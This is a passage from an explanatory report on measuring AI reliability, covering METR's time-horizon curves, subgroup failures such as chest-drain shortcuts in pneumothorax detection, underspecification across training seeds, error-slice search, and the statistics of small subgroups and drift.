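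People also make mistakes on these questions. For every seed in the final set, at least three of four human raters gave the right answer, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Astra scored higher, at 97.8%, but its score covers the variations as well as the seeds. The raters' score doesn't measure how often a person would get all 16 answers in a family right, so we can't tell from this exam whether people are more reliable than the best models.

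Google also develops some of the models it tested. The ranking doesn't obviously favour the company, since a competitor came first, but outsiders can inspect only 112 of the prompts. Google keeps the other 432 private so that developers can't train models on the answers. As a result, other researchers can't check most of the answer key or whether the variations in a family are equally difficult, and they have to trust Google to keep the private prompts out of its own training data.

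### Improving one kind of robustness

A developer who finds that a model is sensitive to one kind of change can train it on more examples of that change. Researchers at the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory studied whether improving one kind of reliability in this way also improves others. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that funded the project, published a summary. The team evaluated more than 500 image models on three tasks: recognising animal species, classifying cancer in medical images, and identifying land use from satellite images.

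They scored each model in five ways. For a system that looks for tumours, these would be:

- its accuracy on images from the same type of scanner as its training images;
- its accuracy on images from other hospitals or other makes of scanner;
- its ability to recognise that a new type of tumour is outside its experience;
- the calibration of its confidence that an image shows a tumour;
- its accuracy on images that someone has altered to deceive it.

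Almost every change to the training improved only one of the five. For example, adding slightly edited copies of the training images made models more accurate on slightly different images, but did not clearly improve their calibration or their ability to recognise unfamiliar cases. This makes sense, because the edited copies train a model to ignore those particular edits. They contain no unfamiliar tumours and no information about how confident the model should be.

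The main exception was pre-training, in which a model learns from a large general collection of data before training on the specific task. It raised the team's combined reliability score by more than 10% compared with starting from scratch, but slightly lowered accuracy on familiar data. Language models already go through pre-training, so their developers can't get the same gain by adding it.

The Stanford team studied image classifiers, so its figures may not apply to language models. But the results of Humanity's First Exam fit the same pattern, since longer reasoning helped much more with text than with pictures. CSET concludes that properties nobody has measured, including performance in real use, may not improve when the measured ones do. A developer who trains a model to handle one list of rewordings should therefore test it on other rewordings, and on other kinds of change, before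 claiming that it is more robust in general.

### Variations that nobody tested

In all these experiments, researchers choose the variations and decide which changes shouldn't matter, so they can leave out much of what happens in practice. In one experiment from *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), the researchers asked four models what they would attend to first, for example an unframed watercolour left out in the rain or a healthy dog in a waterproof coat. They reworded 262 of these prompts and discarded any rewrite that either of two judges rejected. The rewording produced no statistically reliable shift in the models' choices, though the paper limits this conclusion to the rewrites tested. Filtering out faulty rewrites makes the comparison fair, but it also excludes the kind of muddled wording that real users write.

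Statistical error bars don't cover this gap. Kelly and colleagues calculated theirs by drawing 136 families at random from the exam, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score, a process they ran 10,000 times. They drew whole families because the four prompts in a family are related and so aren't independent evidence. Treating each family as either passed or failed gives a rough 95% margin of 4.5 points either side of Astra's 92.4%. That margin describes how much the score might change with another 136 families that the same team wrote and selected in the same way, not how much it might change with photographs from a scratched phone camera or questions from someone writing in a second language.

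A robustness score also can't serve as a failure rate without an operational profile that includes how often each kind of variation occurs. A company that reads scanned insurance claims could take a random sample of real scans, count how many are creased, crooked or partly covered by a stamp, and weight the test results accordingly. Humanity's First Exam has no such profile, and every family counts equally. The exam also consists of single questions without tools, so it doesn't measure what happens when an agent misreads a picture and then acts on the mistake.

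Certification is difficult because the conditions an AI system will face are hard to list. An aircraft manufacturer can name a condition, such as instrument flight in poor visibility, and show that the airplane is safe in it. A company whose agent handles refunds can test thousands of phrasings and fix the ones that fail, but it can't list every phrasing a customer might use. These tests are good at finding weaknesses, but to put an upper limit on how often the agent still fails, the company would need a sample of real requests that it had not used to improve the system.

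## Comparing performance across kinds of task

A sample of real requests will usually contain several kinds of task, and a system that does one kind well may do badly on another that looks no harder. Researchers call this "jagged" performance. A jagged system fails some tasks that people find easy and solves some that they find hard. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives examples of both. AI systems can't solve some simple problems about space and everyday physics that people solve quickly, but they can quickly do rote mathematics that would take a person an extremely long time.

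An examiner who sees a surgeon perform a difficult operation can assume that the surgeon can read a thermometer. Jaggedness makes this kind of inference, from hard tasks to easy ones, unsafe for AI systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's impression, not a measurement, but it concerns the model that came first in Humanity's First Exam.

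### Failures on easy questions

In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues examined errors on easy questions by comparing smaller models with larger ones that had more training in following instructions. On average, the models did better on questions that people found easier, but even the larger models made some errors at every level of difficulty. The larger models also avoided fewer questions than earlier models did, and more often gave wrong answers that looked sensible. In *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the study, Schellaert argued that human supervision would not solve the problem, because people rely too much on the models and fail to recognise wrong answers.

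Those models are now old, but the team later collected dozens of similar failures from newer systems, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team describes these examples as anecdotal, so they can't show how often such failures happen. In Humanity's First Exam, a much more recent test, the best models made few errors on easy questions, but they still made some.

There is less evidence on whether models now decline tasks when they should. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents were no better than older ones at distinguishing their successes from their failures on GAIA, and an agent that can't do this can't identify which tasks to decline.

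### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a person takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR applies it to newer models. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

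METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task, normally six times, and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

S(t) is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. It is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable. When t equals h, S(t) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

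The 80% horizon is the task length at which S(t) is 0.8, which is h × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a shallower curve (a smaller β) makes the difference larger. Neither horizon is the time an agent spends working, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its 50% horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Its estimated 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, although Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives 4 hours.

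METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, a tester needs enough tasks that the agent fails, and only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.6, for which the estimate was 12 hours with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact.

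*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title also states that measuring these capabilities has become harder, so longer tasks do not seem to have removed the difficulty.

### How well human time predicts failure

Even within METR's own tasks, the time a task takes humans is an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, fitting a flexible curve to the relation between human time and AI difficulty. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was barely harder for the AI systems than a 2-minute one. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time.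 Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

AI performance also varies widely among tasks that take people similar amounts of time. METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and looked at its results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even if it had a 50% chance of success on every task in the mixed third, variance within tasks would be about 0.08, a third of the total of 0.25. Differences between tasks would account for at least two-thirds of the variance.

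So "a 50% chance on a two-hour task" describes few actual tasks. An operator would do better to find out what distinguishes the tasks GPT-5 always solves from those it always fails, and task length doesn't contain that information.

### From 80% to 99.9%

A success rate of 50% or 80% is too low for most work that nobody checks. Marcus makes this objection to METR's chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, noting that it has no data at 95% or 99%. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that the result would be far more sensitive to faults in the tasks. For example, if one short task in 200 had a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent would appear to fail 0.5% of the time.

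It is possible to read a 99.9% horizon off the fitted curve anyway, but the answer then depends mostly on which curve the analyst chose. Ord proposed a simpler one. He assumed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of a task (in human time) if it has not failed already. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a sample, and the 50% horizon, T₅₀, is a half-life:

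$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

One reason to expect this pattern is that a long task may consist of smaller ones that must all succeed. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord found that his curve fitted METR's early data about as well as the logistic curve, with one fewer parameter.

Under a constant hazard, the horizon at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. That makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. Ord estimated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. At the more recent pace of a doubling every four months, the delay would be about two years.

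The table applies three curves to Mythos Preview, treating its 50% horizon as exactly 16 hours. The Weibull curve, which engineers often use to model component lifetimes, extends Ord's formula by letting the hazard rise or fall during a task. The Weibull and logistic curves both pass through the 50% and 80% estimates. The constant-hazard curve has only one adjustable number, so it can match only the 50% estimate.

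| Curve | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (METR) | 16 h | 3 h 06 min | 1 h 11 min | 4 min | 16 s |
| Weibull | 16 h | 3 h 06 min | 1 h 03 min | 2 min | 4 s |
| Constant hazard (Ord) | 16 h | 5 h 09 min | 2 h 26 min | 14 min | 83 s |

The logistic and Weibull curves are hard to tell apart at 90% but differ by a factor of almost four at 99.9%. The 99.9% estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Using Naam's figure of 4 hours at 80% would raise the logistic curve's estimate from 16 seconds to 58.

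All three curves also assume that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. Zhou and colleagues found no range of easy tasks on which the models they tested were almost perfectly reliable. An agent that misreads one request in 200, whatever the request's length, never reaches 99.9% success, so it has no 99.9% horizon.

### Objections to the constant hazard

Ord's constant-hazard model tends to predict 80% horizons that are too long. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizons at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80% (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*), whereas Ord's model predicts 93 minutes for 80%. A mistake in METR's curve fitting explains some of the difference. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the mistake made every curve slightly too shallow and generally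 lowered the 80% horizons. But the 80% horizon for Mythos Preview, which METR added after correcting the mistake, is also well below the 5 hours 9 minutes that Ord's model predicts.

The constant-hazard model doesn't fit people well either. In Kwa and colleagues' data, people succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, which implies about 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but the actual figure was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though he noted that mixing people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

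Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him as concluding that the hazard falls systematically as a task goes on. Zhao argues that this conclusion doesn't follow from horizon curves, because differences between tasks can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. For example, if half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry none, an agent succeeds at 75% of one-hour tasks and 62.5% of two-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, 75% success at one hour would imply only 56% at two hours. The overall hazard therefore appears to fall, although it is constant within each task.

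Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. In a broad class of models where the hazard is constant within each task, the chance that two independent runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. By the same reasoning, the 50% horizon for four successes in four runs should be four times shorter than the horizon for a single run. An analysis that Zhao cites found it only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

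Either the hazard rises during a task, or human time is a loose measure of difficulty, so that some tasks succeed on every run and others fail on every run. Zhao's tests reject a steady or falling hazard for five leading models in METR's older data, under assumptions that can't be checked with those data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Researchers would need to observe the same task at several lengths to settle this.

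Whether an operator can make an agent safer by giving it shorter jobs depends on why the agent fails. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a job, an agent with an 80% chance of completing a one-hour job would have an 89% chance of completing half of it. If the failures come from the kind of job, cutting it in half may not help.

### Work that a program cannot mark

Kwa and colleagues used only tasks with answers that a computer program could score. Companies train models heavily on such tasks through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. This method is harder to apply when success is vaguely defined or takes months to confirm.

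METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially and that models were stronger at coding than at judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These two kinds of task are a small sample of those that require judgement. METR's own researchers judged the first, though they are experts in designing such tests.

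Coding tasks in real companies also seem much harder than METR's. Naam compared horizons at 80% success using figures Google and OpenAI published about their own staff's use of AI. The horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, though Naam had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizons he expected from METR's trend were 41 and 33 times longer.

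Those ratios exaggerate the difference between test tasks and real ones. Naam estimated the horizons of the companies' current models from scores on a general index of AI capability, not from METR measurements of those models. METR's human times also come from people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster. Even if the full factor of ten applies, real tasks would still have horizons three to four times shorter than test tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* gives plausible reasons for this, drawn from METR's own list of limitations. Few of the test tasks penalise mistakes or require the agent to economise on a scarce resource, and none involves working with other agents.

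### Whether the unevenness is shrinking

The case for optimism is that a model whose time horizons keep growing will eventually be good at every task of a given length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software at areas such as self-driving and using computer programs. Horizons differed greatly between areas but grew exponentially at similar rates. The high scores on Humanity's First Exam also suggest that the best models have few gaps left in basic skills, at least outside vision.

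However, the gap between two areas persists if both improve at the same rate. If an agent's horizon is 100 times shorter in one area than in another and both double every four months, the ratio stays at 100 and the weaker area remains about two years and three months behind. Whether users notice the gap depends on what they do with better models. A clinic that always needs the same ten-minute task would stop noticing it once the weaker horizon was long enough for that task, while a company that gives its agents longer jobs as soon as they improve would keep encountering it.

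The differences could disappear if growth sped up. METR (2026) acknowledges a good argument that an AI with fully general abilities would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. METR also notes that there is little data on how that would happen. For now, the evidence supports the optimistic view for short tasks with checkable answers, but not for work that calls for judgement, where the usual training method is weakest. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

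### The mix of tasks

A benchmark's overall result depends on how many tasks of each kind its designers included. For example, when METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55% and its estimates for several GPT-4 versions fell by 35% to 57%, although the models had not changed (METR, 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1*). Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error.

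A benchmark's mix of tasks differs from the mix that any particular user gives a model. Suppose two companies give Mythos Preview jobs that take a person 10 minutes, 3 hours 6 minutes or 16 hours, and METR's curve holds exactly for both. The predicted success rates are 98%, 80% and 50% respectively.

| Company | 10-minute jobs | 3-hour jobs | 16-hour jobs | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
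| First | 70% | 25% | 5% | 91% |
| Second | 10% | 40% | 50% | 67% |

The same agent fails almost four times as often at the second company. Even if METR measured the curve perfectly, each company would have to count its jobs by length to know its own failure rate. It would also have to check that the curve applies to those jobs, which Naam's figures give good reason to doubt.

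## Subgroups where a good average hides failure

A company can count its jobs by length because it knows how long each one takes. Other groups of cases are harder to count, since nobody has recorded what their members have in common. Every group still affects the average in the same way. If regime r makes up a share w_r of all cases, and the system fails on a fraction e_r of them, the overall error is

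$$E=\sum_r w_r\,e_r$$

Suppose a system that reads medical scans makes no mistakes on common cases but misses one rare disease half of the time. If 1% of scans show the disease, the system's overall error rate is only 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%, so its average accuracy of 99.5% hides how often it fails patients with that disease.

Because no term in the sum can exceed the total, the formula also limits each group's error rate, e_r, to at most E/w_r. With an overall error of 0.5%, the system can fail on at most 5% of the cases in a group that makes up 10% of the total, but it could fail on every case in a group that makes up 0.5%. A good average is therefore fairly strong evidence about large groups, but it doesn't rule out complete failure in a group whose share of cases is no bigger than the overall error rate.

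The average also moves when the mix of cases changes. The table compares the scan reader at two hospitals with a new version that misses fewer rare cases. Neither version makes mistakes on common cases.

| System and hospital | Share of rare cases | Error on rare cases | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, first hospital | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Old version, second hospital | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
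| New version, second hospital | 5% | 40% | 2.0% |

A buyer who saw only the first and last rows would think the new version was four times worse, although it is better on rare cases and just as good on the rest.

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) describe a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. They point out that its accuracy would rise sharply on a test with only light-skinned faces, without any change in the program.

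### Predicting research results

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) tested how well ChatGPT could predict the results of business research. They asked it whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 marketing and management journal articles was true or false, using the same prompt ten times per hypothesis, and marked an answer right if it matched the article's finding. In mid-2025, GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time overall but only 16.4% of the time on hypotheses that the research had not supported. A year earlier, GPT-3.5 had scored 76.5% overall and 13.6% on unsupported hypotheses.

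The article doesn't give the number of supported hypotheses, but their minimum share can be calculated from the weighted average. If s is the share that the research supported and a is the model's accuracy on those, then 0.80 = s·a + (1 − s)·0.164. Since a can't exceed 1, s must be at least 0.76. A program that always answered "supported" would therefore have scored at least 76%, and it would have beaten GPT-5 mini if the model was right on fewer than about 96% of the supported hypotheses.

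Cicek and colleagues adjust for guessing by comparing the model with a coin toss, which gives an "effective accuracy" of 60%. This overstates the model's performance when most of the right answers are the same. Cohen's kappa, the statistic they cite, normally accounts for how often each answer occurs. It is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and their figures imply a kappa of at most about 0.23.

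They attribute the result to the model's tendency to confirm whatever statement it is given. The model could also be guessing sensibly, because most of the hypotheses in these articles had support, and a forecaster who couldn't tell the good ones from the bad would score best by always answering "supported". Either way, the model is little use to a manager who wants to know which ideas will fail. If half of a company's ideas were bad and the model's accuracy on each kind didn't change, it would be right at most 58% of the time.

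Repeating the question would not have exposed most of these errors. GPT-5 mini was right in all ten runs on 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong in all ten on 13.9%. The hypotheses it got wrong every time accounted for about 70% of its wrong answers. Cicek and colleagues advise managers to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. That would catch the unstable cases, but when all ten answers agreed, they were still wrong 16% of the time.

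The exact percentages deserve some caution because a study can fail to support a true hypothesis, and because developers have released much stronger models since GPT-5 mini.

### Chest drains

The same problem occurs in medical imaging, where the group a model handles badly can contain the patients in most danger. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term hidden stratification for data with unrecognised groups of cases that may affect how well a model works. Their best-known example concerns pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space around the lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain.

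A radiologist looked through the errors of a model that detects pneumothorax on chest X-rays and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. He then labelled the test images for drains. The model's overall AUC, the ranking score used in the flight experiment, was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. When the model reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time for images with a drain and 60% for images without.

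About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test had a drain, meaning those patients had already received treatment. These cases largely determined the average. The model was worst at finding untreated cases, which can be fatal.

A model can also do worse on a subgroup without using any such shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that found 98.1% of hip fractures on pelvic X-rays, but only 90.0% of the subtle fractures and 91.1% of one less common type. They suggest that rarity, faint visual signs and poor labels all contribute to such gaps, and warn that serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones.

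*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* shows that CheXNet, an early chest X-ray model, did poorly on pneumothorax cases without tubes, whatever the size of the pneumothorax. Its measured performance rose notably as testers increased the proportion of cases with tubes.

### Newer imaging models

Developers now often build imaging tools by adapting foundation models, which already have general pre-training on images. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) tested eight of these models on chest X-rays in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*. With a simple classifier added to each, AUC for pneumothorax ranged from 0.87 to 0.96.

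In Li and colleagues' data, 74% of the 2,379 images with a pneumothorax showed a chest tube, compared with 11% of the 2,379 images without one. A rule that labeled an image "pneumothorax" whenever it found a tube would be right on 81% of the images without examining the lungs. Li and colleagues conclude from their breakdown by subgroup that the models used tubes in this way. The models also did badly at outlining the pneumothorax, a task in which finding the tube doesn't help. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, they scored 0.22 to 0.43 before further training, but 0.89 to 0.94 when outlining the heart.

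*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested six models that learn from X-rays together with written reports. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) say in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* that all six did better on images with drains. They then studied one of the six more closely and found an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without, a much smaller gap than the 2019 audit found.

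This comparison may understate how much a model relies on drains in general use, so it is too early to conclude that the problem has nearly gone. Each of the two groups apparently included patients with and without a pneumothorax. If every image in a group shows a drain, a model can't use the drain to tell those patients apart. The drain labels were also poor. People had labelled the images with a pneumothorax, but another AI model had labelled the rest. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images and found drains in three that were labelled as having none.

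The choice of measure can also hide a weak group. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) divided patients by how likely a pneumothorax seemed before the X-ray, based on their clinical context. AUC was about the same for the least likely quarter (0.86) and the most likely quarter (0.84). But a hospital has to choose a score above which the system raises an alarm. When a single threshold was set so that the model correctly cleared 95% of all patients without a pneumothorax, it found 60% of cases in the most likely quarter and only 27% in the least likely.

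The model ranked patients equally well within each quarter but gave lower scores to the unexpected cases, so more of them fell below the threshold. The AUC did not reveal this problem, which matters because doctors probably need the most help with unexpected cases. A separate threshold for the least likely quarter raised detection there to 43% but also caused more false alarms.

*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* used CT scans to establish which patients had a visible abnormality. It found that the product performed best on pneumothorax and fractures, was weaker on subtle or diffuse abnormalities, and varied in performance between hospitals. The weak subgroups therefore differ between products, so a hospital can't assume that a new system has the same ones as the models in older audits.

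### Identical training, different weaknesses

Two models with the same design can even have different weaknesses. Many models learned the same shortcut from images with drains because it helped them in training. In other cases, the training data don't settle which features a model should use, so the choice depends on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on ordinary test data. Those models may still behave very differently on other data.

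Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, with the same data and settings. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary test poorly predicted its score on the altered images. A classifier with much more pre-training was more accurate, but its copies also diverged on altered images.

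D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in medical models. Ten copies of a system that detects eye disease varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from their training than on the standard test. Ten copies of a system that classifies skin conditions had similar overall accuracy but differed more within some skin types. Judging from that test, some copies treated skin types more equally than others, although the developers had trained them all the same way.

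A subgroup test result therefore applies only to the model tested. If a developer tests one model on every skin type and then trains another with the same procedure, the second model needs its own test, even if its overall accuracy is identical. D'Amour and colleagues also suggest that, since many models do equally well on the ordinary test, a developer may be able to choose one that behaves better in other conditions without giving up average accuracy.

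### Searching for groups that nobody labelled

Finding a group that nobody thought to record is harder than comparing groups that are already recorded, such as skin types. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three approaches. Experts can list the important groups in advance and label them in the test data, which works only for groups they think of. An auditor can look through the system's mistakes for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains, but may overlook a rare one. A program can also search for groups with high error rates.

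Such a group is often called an error slice. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding a group whose error exceeds the overall error by a chosen margin and whose members are as alike as possible. Without the second condition, the program could collect all the mistakes without showing what they have in common. The search also needs data the model did not train on, because a large model may get almost every training example right.

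*VISLIX* (2025) describes tools that search recorded attributes for frequent combinations, which for a hospital might be older women scanned on one make of machine. These tools can't find the drain problem unless the records mention drains. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures don't always match the attributes available to developers.

Other programs use the images themselves. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers before it gives an answer, and images that the network processes in similar ways have similar lists. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means clustering to group images with similar lists, tried dividing them into two to five groups, and compared error rates between the groups. For pneumothorax, 84% of the images in the low-error group had a drain, compared with 17% in the high-error group, so a person looking at the two groups could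 have spotted the problem. The method failed on X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, where the groups it found hardly differed in the features that mattered.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a reason to expect such failures. Training teaches a network to ignore details irrelevant to its task, such as the noise of a particular scanner. If that noise still causes mistakes, the affected images may not have similar lists of numbers, so clustering won't group them.

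Language models pose a further difficulty because there may be no single right answer. *BehaviorBox* (2025) therefore looks for kinds of text on which one model does better than another, instead of text on which a model is wrong. That can help a developer choose between models, but it can't reveal a weakness they share.

It is also hard to tell how well the search programs work. *CB-SLICE* (2026) compares several of them by checking whether they recover weak groups that researchers already know about. One of its measures takes the ten most typical members of each group a program finds and counts how many belong to the known group. A high score shows that the program can find groups of that kind. If the program finds none in a new system, the system may have no weak groups, or it may have some that the program can't detect.

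### Small groups and false alarms

The groups an auditor finds suspicious are usually small, which makes their success rates hard to measure precisely. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), which grows as n shrinks. The 90% detection rate for subtle hip fractures came from 38 fractures, of which the model missed about four. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from roughly 76% to 96%.

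Even a very large study can have subgroups too small to rule out failure. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covered 45,602 women and compared screening with and without AI as the second reader of each mammogram. It found no notable differences across 29 subgroups, but 25 of those had fewer than 300 cancers. Among women screened on Siemens machines, the AI arm detected 5.7 percentage points fewer cancers, with an interval from 14.3 points fewer to no difference. That group had 35 cancers, so the gap amounts to two cancers. The data are compatible with anything from equal performance to the AI arm missing an extra one in seven cancers.

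Comparing many groups creates the opposite risk, which is false alarms. If 29 groups are all equally good and an auditor tests each one at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^29, or 77%, assuming the tests are independent. The skin study is a milder example. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether the copies varied more within a skin type than within a random group of the same size. They shuffled the skin-type labels many times and measured the variation after each shuffle. For type IV, one of the four skin types they examined, only 3% of the shuffles produced as much variation as the real labels. With four independent tests, at least one result that extreme would turn up by chance about 11% of the time. The researchers present the finding as exploratory, which seems right.

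Automatic searches make this much worse. With ten yes-or-no attributes, an auditor can define 59,048 groups by fixing the value of one or more attributes and leaving the others open. The system will appear to perform very badly on some of those groups by luck alone.

A common correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so with 29 groups the threshold falls from 5% to 0.17%. This reduces false alarms but makes a real failure in a small group easier to miss. Burnell and colleagues recommend large and varied test sets, corrections for multiple comparisons, and choosing the important groups in advance where possible. An auditor who finds a group by searching can also test the system on new cases from that group. When lives depend on a system, it makes sense to follow up weak groups even if they might be false alarms, because missing a real failure is usually worse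 than doing extra testing.

### Publishing individual results

Outsiders can do this work only if they can see how the system did on each case. The radiologist found the drain problem by looking at individual mistakes, and he could not have found it from an AUC of 0.87. Burnell and colleagues want researchers to publish the result and known features of every test case, and to break down the results by those features. They cite an analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. In one comparison they describe, an AI system outperformed six radiologists overall at breast cancer screening but missed several cancers that all six had found.

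There are practical objections to releasing item-level data. Labelling cases takes time, and medical data may be too private to release. Researchers may also fear that others will find flaws in their systems. Publishing test questions also lets developers train on them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that the effort and the risk of such training are manageable. To show that release is feasible, they built an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 test items.

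A deeper objection is that some aggregation is unavoidable. Burnell himself says in VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks* that results from thousands of cases are hard to interpret and that averages let readers understand them quickly. One attempt at one case gives only a success or a failure, so even a subgroup's error rate is an average. Whoever approves or rejects a system must also weigh the groups against each other.

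The objection is correct, but it doesn't justify publishing the average alone. Any average also depends on how its parts are weighted. Burnell and colleagues give the example of BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks for language models, in which understanding sports counts as much towards the overall score as reasoning about causes. If the individual results are public, a hospital can weight them to match its own patients and look separately at the groups in which a mistake would do the most harm.

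Buyers of medical AI often can't check how well a product works for even basic subgroups. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined the published information on 20 products approved in Japan and found none that reported performance by age, sex or ethnicity. Three gave separate results for different makes of scanner. One of the three, a system for finding lung nodules, detected 65% of nodules on GE machines and 69% on Canon machines.

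## Comparing model versions and tracking performance over time

A published test result describes one version of a system when it was tested. By the time a buyer reads the result, the system may perform differently for one of three reasons. The developer may have replaced the model. The company that runs the model may have changed how it is served, for example the hardware, the software that picks each token, or the hidden instructions before the user's question. Or the world may have changed while the model and its servers stayed the same, which is called drift.

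A user can partly distinguish a change in the system from drift in the cases it receives by keeping two tests. One is a fixed set of cases whose right answers never change, such as old scans with confirmed diagnoses. The other is a new sample of recent cases that people label each month. If the score on the fixed set falls by more than chance would explain, the system has changed. If only the score on the monthly sample falls, the likely cause is drift.

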